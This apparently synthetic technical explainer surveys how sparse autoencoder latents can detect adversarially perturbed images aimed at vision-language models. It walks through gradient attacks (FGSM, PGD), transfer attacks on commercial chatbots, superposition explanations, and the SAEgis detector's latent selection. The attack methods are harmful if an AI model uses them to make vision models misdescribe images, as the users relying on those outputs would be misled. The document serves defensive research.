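# Detecting adversarially perturbed inputs with sparse autoencoder latents

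## Adversarial perturbations, sparse autoencoders and the detection task

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, optimised to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or one chosen by an attacker. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial detection is the task of telling perturbed inputs from ordinary ones, so a system can reject suspect inputs before anyone acts on the model's output.

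A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a short list of active units. Researchers developed SAEs mainly to make neural networks easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (Wang et al., 2026) introduces SAEgis, which uses an SAE to detect attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), models that take an image and a text prompt and produce text. Wang and colleagues found that some SAE units respond more to attacked images than to clean ones, although nobody trained the SAE to tell the two apart.

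### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier f that assigns a label f(x) to an input x, the perturbed input x′ = x + δ is adversarial if the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖ₚ, is at most a budget ε and the label changes, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, the new label must also be one the attacker chose in advance. A person should still give x′ the original label, since otherwise the perturbation has changed what the input shows.

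The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked Google's chatbot Bard with a limit of 16/255, so each colour value could change by up to 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

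To find a δ that works, an attacker can borrow the machinery of training. Training a network involves a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and the gradient of L with respect to the weights θ. The same computation, carried back as far as the input, gives the gradient with respect to each pixel. The attacker then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

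Here y is the correct label and α is the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient for each pixel and discards its magnitude. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. A targeted attack computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

With a single step from the original image and α = ε, the formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In the paper's best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". With many smaller steps, the formula is projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM sacrifices strength for speed, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness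 of Neural Networks*, and PGD produces stronger attacks. Stevinson and colleagues run PGD for 50 steps of ε/4 from each of five starting points. Without the projection, 50 such steps could move a pixel by up to 12.5 times the limit ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the strength of PGD by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjecture that no attack restricted to gradient information will do much better. This evidence is empirical and does not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss that gradient-based search would miss.

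Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using only a linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the perturbation shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift increases the sum, which rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5, although no input moves by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.03 if the weights are equal in magnitude. An adversarial perturbation is therefore a very particular pattern, and a detector may be able to find traces of it even where the pixels look unremarkable.

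### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in the formula above requires the model's weights. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has less information, perhaps only the text returned by a commercial service. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a threat by the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal (any wrong output, or a chosen one) and the perturbation budget.

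An attacker can fool a model without having its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one adversarial example often misleads several models with different architectures and training data. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are public and submits the perturbed image to the victim model. Zhao and colleagues attacked several open VLMs this way, using the public image-and-text models CLIP and BLIP as surrogates. They stress that success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are. An attacker who can send the victim many queries can instead estimate the gradient from how the answers change.

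Attacks have also succeeded against commercial systems. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used only surrogate models to make Bard describe images wrongly in 22% of attempts. Wang and colleagues cite *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (X. Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports success rates near 100% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

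An attacker who has every weight of the VLM may still not know that the system includes a detector. An adaptive attack is designed to both fool the model and evade the detector, which makes it a much harder test than a white-box or transfer attack on the model alone.

### Where an image goes in a vision-language model

In a typical open VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, a projection layer converts them to the width the language model requires, and the language model processes them along with the prompt to generate text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) presented LLaVA, an early and influential design in which the projection is a single trainable matrix. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, likens the projection's output to a short sequence of "visual words" that share a vector space with ordinary text.

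Wang and colleagues built SAEgis on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's dimensions. A preprocessing step resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. The vision encoder, a 32-layer transformer, divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes 1,280 numbers for each patch. The projection layer joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network that outputs 2,048 numbers, the width of the language model. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore yields 1,024 patches and, after the projection, 256 image tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the model then treats these vectors like any other token embeddings in its context.

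Each vector along this route is a dense activation, meaning that nearly all of its numbers differ from zero. A detector can read these vectors at any layer, from the first block of the vision encoder onwards. In Qwen2.5-VL, all visual information passes through the projection layer, which makes that layer an obvious place to look. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) instead describes DeepStack, which feeds visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model. Wang and colleagues avoided the newer Qwen3-VL series because of this mechanism, since they wanted to see what each layer contributes. Their measurements therefore come from an architecture that suits a single-layer detector better than some of its successors do.

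A VLM that describes images has no fixed list of labels, so an attack has to change the free-form text it generates. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the captioning model BLIP-2 described a clean picture of an armchair as "a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado". The attackers then perturbed the picture, using a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911 as their target. A human viewer would still see the armchair, but BLIP-2's caption became "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown". In a conversation about another perturbed image, MiniGPT-4 also answered follow-up questions with replies about the attackers' target. Chen and colleagues observed that under untargeted attacks, Bard would misdescribe the image, reply as if there were no image, or refuse the request.

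### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a dense activation h, a vector of d numbers, and computes a code z of n numbers, the latents, where n is usually much larger than d. The decoder computes an approximation ĥ of the original activation from the code. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two maps are:

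z = ReLU( E(h − c) + b )

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations. The approximation ĥ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus the offset. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents and so pushes them towards zero, with λ setting how hard. Some such pressure is necessary: with more latents than dimensions and no constraint, an autoencoder could copy h exactly and reveal nothing about its structure. The appeal for interpretability is that a network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), in which case no single coordinate of h lines up with a single feature, whereas a latent might.

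This works at least some of the time on image models. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs of this kind on the activations of pretrained vision transformers, using one vector per image patch and leaving the transformers unchanged. One latent for CLIP was active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon drawings of crashes. The closest counterpart they found in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, did not respond reliably to the same pictures. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and whether it matches a feature that the network itself uses needs to be checked case by case.

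With the L1 penalty, the number of active latents, written L0, varies from one activation to the next, and one can control it only indirectly, by adjusting λ and measuring the resulting L0. The penalty also shrinks all positive latents, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems with a TopK SAE. Its encoder is z = TopK(E(h − c)), which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. L0 is then k for every token, except in the rare case that some of the k largest values are negative, since their code sets those to zero too. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, fixing the total number of active latents over a batch of tokens while letting the count for each token vary.

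A toy case with two-dimensional activations and four latents illustrates the difference. The offsets are zero, and the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder. The table gives the value of each latent for three activations, before any sparsity rule is applied.

| Direction of the latent | h = (1.4, 1.5) | h = (1.5, 1.4) | h = (0.2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
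| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.04 | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.06 |

A TopK SAE with k = 1 encodes the first activation as (0, 0, 2.04, 0). Decoding gives 2.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.224, 1.632), with a squared reconstruction error of 0.0484. A slight shift to the activation in the second column changes the code to (0, 0, 0, 2.04). A different latent is now active, but L0 and the reconstruction error are the same. By contrast, a ReLU SAE with b = −1.45 for every latent has three active latents in the first column and only one in the third, so its L0 changes.

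The first two activations in the example were deliberately set close together, so it shows that a small shift can swap latents, but not how often this happens in a real network. SAEgis uses a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of which are active on each token. An attack cannot raise that number, so a 256-token image has 16,384 activations whether it is clean or attacked. The signal to look for is therefore a change in which latents are active and how strongly they respond.

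An SAE's nominal size can also overstate the number of usable latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they never activated any more, when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Dead latents carry no signal, so the nominal 32,768 is an upper bound on the number a detector can choose from.

### Detection as classification

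Wang and colleagues treat detection as binary classification of images. The detector scores each image and flags it as attacked if the score exceeds a threshold. The correct label depends only on whether someone perturbed the image, so a perturbed image that failed to fool the VLM still counts as attacked, and a clean image that the VLM describes badly counts as clean.

On one of their tests, with 100 clean and 100 attacked photographs, SAEgis reached a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98%. These counts fit the two figures:

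| | Flagged as attacked | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 98 | 2 |
| Clean images | 3 | 97 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, here 98 out of 101. Recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flagged, 98 out of 100. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.970 × 0.98 / (0.970 + 0.98), or 97.5%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flagged, 3 out of 100. A higher threshold generally lowers both the false positive rate and recall.

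On a test set where half the images are attacked, a detector that flags every image has 100% recall and 50% precision, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. A detector that scores near 66.7% has therefore learned almost nothing useful. F1 also depends on how common attacks are, because precision does. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked, and the detector performs as in the table. It catches 98 of the attacked images but also flags 2,997 clean ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the proportion of attacked images, so they are a better guide to how a detector would perform in service.

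### What "without adversarial training" means

Wang and colleagues describe SAEgis as requiring no adversarial training. Adversarial training updates a network's own weights on perturbed inputs so that it answers them correctly. SAEgis instead freezes the VLM's weights and trains only the SAE, minimizing reconstruction error on half a million samples from FineVision, an open dataset of images and text. This training uses no attacked images and no labels that separate clean inputs from attacked ones.

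Attacked images are used after the SAE is trained, to find which of its 32,768 latents matter. Wang and colleagues compare responses to 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and keep the latents that respond more to the attacked images. They set the threshold on another 100 clean images. With only ten attacked images, F1 was still around 80% in a test that selected latents on medical images and then tested detection on ordinary photographs.

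The phrase is accurate about the weights but could easily mislead readers, because building SAEgis still requires images perturbed by at least one attack method, and the resulting latents depend on which method is used. A detector built without attacked images would have to flag inputs that look unusual by some general measure. The SAE's reconstruction error is the natural candidate, but Wang and colleagues found that it differed negligibly between clean and attacked images.

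## Why a perturbation might show up in sparse latents

SAE training doesn't reward latents for reacting to attacks, but some react anyway. The most developed explanation builds on superposition. Features that share a layer's dimensions overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and later experiments both support and complicate the idea.

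### Overlapping features

The argument assumes that each feature a network represents, such as fur or printed text, corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. The activation is then a sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Stevinson and colleagues cite much evidence for this assumption, including experiments in which pushing an activation along such a direction changed the model's output. The assumption has exceptions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) mentions research that found some concepts of time arranged in circles.

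A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more than d features, some of them must overlap. The network reads feature j by projecting the activation onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the true strength of feature j. The second is interference from every other active feature, weighted by its overlap with j.

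Interference stays small on natural inputs because features are sparse. Any one image contains few of the things a network can represent, so most of the aᵢ are zero. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the network can also learn a negative bias that suppresses weak readings. Both protections depend on the total interference staying within its usual range. An attacker can push many features slightly, each in the direction that raises the reading for feature j, until the total interference exceeds what the bias can suppress.

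A layer with 400 dimensions, where each axis carries one feature, can also represent a 401st feature along a direction with an entry of +0.05 on 200 axes and −0.05 on the other 200. The squares of these entries sum to 1, so this direction has the same length as the others. Suppose a clean image activates ten of the first 400 features at strength 1, seven on axes with a positive entry and three on axes with a negative one. The reading for the 401st feature is then (7 − 3) × 0.05 = 0.2, although nothing in the image corresponds to it. A bias of −0.6 removes this false reading, and would also remove the largest one that ten such features could produce, 0.5.

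The attacker now shifts the activation by 0.05 along every axis, up where the entry is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the reading, so 400 of them add 1.0. This raises the reading to 1.2, twice what the bias can cancel, although no other feature has moved by more than a twentieth of its normal strength. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically change the reading by about 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as for Goodfellow's linear unit, with features in place of pixels. In a deep network the effect can also compound, because a false reading in one layer becomes an input to the next, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps.

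Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of the 401 features and its encoder uses the same directions. The number of active latents then depends on the SAE's sparsity rule:

| Sparsity rule | Active latents, clean | Active latents, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.6 | 10 | 11 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.04 | 11 | 204 |
| TopK with k = 10 | 10 | 10 |

Nearly 200 small shifts show up as active latents with the weak bias, but only the false feature appears with the strong bias. In the TopK SAE, the false feature replaces one of the three real features that the attack weakened.

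Interference explains how an attacker can switch on a feature that the image does not show, but it does not guarantee an unusual SAE code. In this example, the attacker's shift is identical to the 401st feature's direction, so a clean image that really contained all eleven features would produce the same activation and the same code. For the code to be unusual, the attack must also produce a combination of features that clean images rarely contain. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to do this in general, because natural data do not activate features in the combinations that interference makes possible.

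### Experiments on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the causal claim on a network small enough that they could measure superposition directly. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each feature the network has learned adds roughly 1 to the sum of the squared weights, so dividing that sum by the number of hidden units gives the number of features per dimension.

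They trained 30 of these networks on data of varying density, from every feature being present in every input to each being present a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and perturbations limited to 10% of the average input's length did more damage to networks with more superposition. With an attack designed by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped despite increased superposition at one point, where features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions along a shared dimension.

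Density is an imperfect experimental control because changing it also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs are active to pass gradients, so sparse inputs should be harder to attack.

They then ran the experiment in the other direction, using adversarial training with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. This lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension at a given density. In an example pair of networks, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinarily trained network as in the robust one. The plots of individual inputs are the most relevant to detection. In the ordinary network, a clean input activated a few features with little overlap, while an attacked input activated many overlapping features at once. In the robust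 network, both kinds of input produced similarly sparse patterns. If this carries over to large models, adversarial training would remove some of the signal that a detector relies on.

Stevinson and colleagues predicted the perturbation itself. In their synthetic task, the input consists of one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A matrix Wₑ compresses the input into m hidden dimensions, and a vector w for each class reads that class's score from them. A perturbation δ therefore changes the gap between the scores of target class k and source class j by (wₖ − wⱼ)·Wₑδ. Among perturbations of equal length, the one that raises this number most is parallel to the vector that multiplies δ:

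δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's hidden direction and the difference of the two class vectors. The perturbation looks arbitrary because it also changes numbers that belong to classes not involved in the attack.

PGD found perturbations close to the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score gap, which makes the match less surprising. A variant with a ReLU on the output gave the same similarities for the two larger sizes.

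Stevinson and colleagues tested causation more directly by removing the overlap. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned class directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attack attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. With the hidden layer fixed at two dimensions, raising the number of classes from two to eight cut accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%. They also forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

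The same theory may explain why transfer attacks work. If two networks have the same arrangement of class directions, up to a rotation, they share the same optimal perturbations. Attacks computed on one network succeeded on another 5% of the time when the training data did not constrain the arrangement, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

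### From toy networks to image classifiers

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction error. They took ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes, and fitted TopK SAEs to their activations with k at 8, 16 and 32. At a given k, more robust classifiers had lower error, which they take as a sign of less superposition because overlap between features makes activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct.

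They write that they have no hypothesis for what else would lower the error. One possibility is that adversarial training makes a network discard fine detail. Its activations would then be simpler, and any compression method would reconstruct them better, however much their features overlapped.

Bereska and colleagues found results that point partly the other way. They also fit SAEs, but they count "effective features". For each latent they compute its share pᵢ of the total activation over a dataset, and then the exponential of the entropy:

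F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

They argue that if superposition made networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere, but it did so only in some networks. On tasks with two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled. On tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. They attribute these differences to capacity, with adversarial training adding defensive features when a network has capacity to spare and removing features when it doesn't.

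The two findings may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and according to Bereska and colleagues, a harder task pushes a network towards fewer features. The papers also use different measures, and neither applies both to the same networks. Still, robustness can evidently improve while the SAE-based count goes up, so more superposition does not always mean more vulnerability.

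The arrangement of features may matter more than their number. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where each class has a feature direction. The first two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from the first class to the second pushes the activation along (−1, 1). If the third direction is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them, the activation's projection onto it does not change. If the third direction is (1, −1)/√2, a push of (−1, 1) changes the projection by −√2, even though the number of features and dimensions is the same.

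They also looked for the effect in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the classification head. For each attack, they compared the overlaps between class directions with how much the perturbation changed each class's score, excluding the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this test concerns the classification head, not features recovered from intermediate layers. An SAE-based detector reads the intermediate layers.

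In the same experiments, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the small gain under attack as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise along with clean accuracy. But the result also means that removing four-fifths of the overlap at the head gave almost no protection. Interference there affected what the attacks did to the other classes and had little influence on whether they succeeded.

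They therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. That weakness may be interference in one network and something else in another.

### Counting active latents

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether attacked images activate more latents than clean ones, as they should if attacks work through interference. They counted active latents (L0) for 100,000 images in each of three conditions, at the first convolution of a ResNet-18 and after each of its four main stages.

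| Position in the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Every attacked average is higher than the clean one. The increase grows with depth under PGD, reaching 2.8 times the clean count at the last stage, but shrinks under FGSM from 29% at stage 1 to 3% and 2% at the last two stages. Gorton and Lewis describe the FGSM increase as staying at a similar level through stage 3, which is inconsistent with these numbers. They suggest that an iterative attack such as PGD is better at exploiting interference that has built up over many layers.

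A detector has to classify one image at a time, so the spread between images matters as much as the averages. The paper gives standard errors, and multiplying them by the square root of 100,000 gives the standard deviations, provided each image counts as one observation. At stage 4 the standard deviation is about 22 latents for clean images and 36 for PGD images. The gap of 225 between their averages is several times larger than either, so L0 alone should separate nearly all PGD images from clean ones. The FGSM gap at the same stage is 2 latents, about a tenth of the clean standard deviation, which is too small to be useful for detection. At stage 1 the FGSM gap is about one and a half clean standard deviations, which is enough for a weak signal.

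According to a correction dated 15 September 2025, a bug in the plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in the accompanying figure. The corrected figure shows a ratio of 2.8 at stage 4, which agrees with the table. Gorton and Lewis trained both TopK SAEs and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and they do not state which kind produced the counts. It was probably the ReLU kind, because every average in the table is above 32. The TopK SAEs had k of at most 32, so they could produce such averages only if the counts pool different positions in the image.

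The layer widths Gorton and Lewis report also don't match a standard ResNet-18. They list 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions for the four stages, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues give 512 for its final representation. Either the list is wrong or the networks were not ResNet-18s. With eight latents per dimension, 351 active latents are about 9% of the dictionary if the layer has 512 dimensions and 2% if it has 2,048. The comparison between clean and attacked images holds either way, since it uses the same SAE on both.

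The more serious gap is that the table includes no images with harmless noise as a control. An SAE trained on clean activations might activate extra latents for any unfamiliar input. The increase also does not appear everywhere. Bereska and colleagues report that the difference between clean and adversarial feature counts in their networks "varies unpredictably", from negligible to substantial.

Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in an exploratory comparison on the vision encoder of a CLIP model. They took 10,000 images that they had attacked successfully, changing no input value by more than 0.02, and compared the latents with those for the original images and for randomly noised ones. The model still answered correctly on 98% of the noised images. Ready-made SAEs expanded each activation from 768 numbers to 49,152 latents. For several layers, the researchers plotted how many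 latents were active, how strongly those latents responded, and how much the sets of active latents overlapped between conditions.

This is the right design for the question, but the reported results do not yet answer it. The appendix presents the comparisons only as plots, without stating whether attacks raise or lower the number of active latents, or whether they differ from noise in that respect. Stevinson and colleagues call the work preliminary and present it as a feasibility test. They tabulate only classification accuracies, which come from a separate test that replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

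### Departing from clean patterns

Wang and colleagues explain SAEgis by saying that an SAE trained to reconstruct activations implicitly learns the patterns of clean images, and that perturbed images activate different latents because they deviate from those patterns. They do not mention superposition in this explanation.

On the most direct reading of this account, an SAE that has learned to rebuild only what clean images produce should have a higher reconstruction error on attacked images. Wang and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that the error barely differed between the two. Readers therefore can't tell how small the differences were or whether the team checked every layer. Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea that attacks push activations into regions the SAE cannot describe. The SAE describes attacked activations about as well as clean ones, but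 it uses different latents to do so.

Interference is compatible with that result, within limits. In the 401-feature example, a TopK SAE with k = 10 reconstructs the clean activation perfectly. Under attack, its error jumps to about 10% of the activation's squared length because the false feature displaces a real one. With k = 11, the SAE can represent all eleven features, and the error is 0.4% for the clean activation and 0.7% for the attacked one, a difference that would be easy to overlook. So an attack that activates a modest number of existing features can leave the error almost unchanged if k is large enough to include them along with the real ones.

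SAEgis keeps only 64 latents per token, so it could not accurately reconstruct the activations if an attack strongly activated hundreds of extra features. The near-tripling of L0 at the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's classifier is therefore a poor model of what happens in SAEgis. Either the extra activations in that classifier are mostly weak, and a TopK rule would discard them with little effect on the reconstruction, or the attacks in the two studies affect the activations differently.

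SAEgis keeps 64 latents active per token, so a detector cannot look for a rise in the total. Wang and colleagues instead count activity only within the 256 latents they selected. If all 32,768 latents were equally active, this set would contain an average of 64 × 256 / 32,768 = 0.5 active latents per token. If an attack raised that to 5, an average of 4.5 fewer latents outside the set would be active per token. Gorton and Lewis's table therefore supports SAEgis only indirectly. It indicates that attacks can disturb sparse codes, but the number of active latents, which rose in their experiment, is fixed in SAEgis.

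### Non-robust features and shared latents

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives an older account, which attributes adversarial examples to the data. It defines a feature as a pattern in the input that helps predict the label. Some features are non-robust, meaning that they are predictive but a tiny change to the pixels can add or remove them. On this account, an attack adds patterns associated with the wrong class. People can't see these patterns, but the network has learned to use them because they help it predict labels.

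The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a training experiment. The researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a human, yet the network learned to classify clean images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes, which is difficult to explain if they are only noise that happens to confuse one network.

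Among superposition researchers, Gorton and Lewis suggest in reply that perturbations carry useful information because they activate interfering combinations of circuits that the network uses. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network encodes it. The same feature could be robust if the network encodes it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. Neither reply refutes the older account, and both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

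The two explanations lead to somewhat different expectations about a detector. If an attack adds patterns typical of dogs to a photograph of a cat, the latents for those patterns should also fire on clean photographs of dogs. Only the mixture of cat and dog latents would be suspicious, and counting activity in one fixed set of latents would be a crude way to find it. Interference can produce stranger combinations, but Stevinson and colleagues' formula depends on the source and target classes, so the affected features should vary from attack to attack.

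The latents that SAEgis selects vary less between image collections than we would expect from either account. Wang and colleagues found that a substantial portion of the 256 selected latents were the same for all three of their collections, including one of medical images. The attacks must therefore have something in common across different kinds of images. Fine texture is an obvious candidate, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers of the vision encoder pick up high-frequency traces of a perturbation. Clean images contain a little fine, noise-like texture, so some latents may respond to it, and an attacked image contains more.

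That explanation requires neither superposition nor non-robust features. If it is correct, a detector built on such latents might also flag grainy photographs and heavily compressed files. Wang and colleagues tested only clean and attacked images, so their results don't show whether the latents respond to attacks or to noise. One could test this by adding random noise of the same size to clean images and counting the same 256 latents.

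## Building a detector from the latents

Once the SAEs are trained, SAEgis needs only a list of latents to monitor and a threshold for flagging an input. The detector compares a count over these latents with the threshold, so it has no trained weights beyond those of the SAEs.

### Training the autoencoders

Wang and colleagues attached SAEs at nine points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, across the vision encoder, the projection layer and the language model. They trained each SAE separately on the activations at its point, using one pass through 500,000 FineVision samples in batches of 16 (31,250 weight updates) and a learning rate of 0.00005. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, and a TopK rule keeps 64 of them active per token. Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed this rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and tested how well the resulting codes worked for image classification, so using the codes for detection is close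 to their original purpose.

Wang and colleagues chose the projection layer for their single-layer detector after a preliminary comparison of the nine points. A combined version also uses the first and eleventh blocks of the vision encoder. If the projection SAE takes the layer's 2,048-number output as input, its encoder and decoder contain 2 × 2,048 × 32,768 weights, or about 134 million. The two vision-block SAEs take 1,280 numbers per patch and have about 84 million weights each. Together, the three SAEs are roughly a tenth of the size of the VLM. Detection uses only the encoders, which contain half of the SAE weights.

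*Watch the Weights* (2025), a paper on monitoring language models, objects that an SAE cannot have a feature for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in a model) unless a sizable part of the SAE's training data triggered that backdoor. The same reasoning applies to SAEgis, because its SAEs were trained without attacked images. Any latent that responds to attacks must have been useful for reconstructing ordinary images. SAEgis could therefore miss an attack that changes the activations in a way no latent describes.

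### Choosing the latents

Wang and colleagues study attacks meant to change how a VLM describes an image, so they pair every image with the same prompt, "Describe this image.", and score latents on image tokens only. The fixed prompt keeps differences in wording from being mistaken for differences between clean and attacked images, but this matters only for SAEs inside the language model. The vision encoder and the projection layer process the image before it is combined with the prompt, so the latents in the final detector don't depend on what the user asks.

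Each latent i gets a score for each image x:

sᵢ(x) = maxₜ aᵢₜ(x) · ln( 1 + nᵢ(x) )

Here aᵢₜ(x) is the latent's activation at image token t, and nᵢ(x) is the number of image tokens where the latent is active. A latent with a peak activation of 0.5 that is active on one token scores 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35. One with a peak of 0.8 that is active on three tokens scores 0.8 × ln 4 = 1.11.

The logarithm balances the score's sensitivity to two kinds of attack. A perturbation spread over the whole image may activate a latent weakly on every token, while one confined to a small patch may activate a latent strongly on a few. With the logarithm, a latent active on all 256 tokens of an image scores four times as high as one with the same peak on three tokens. With the plain token count, it would score 85 times as high.

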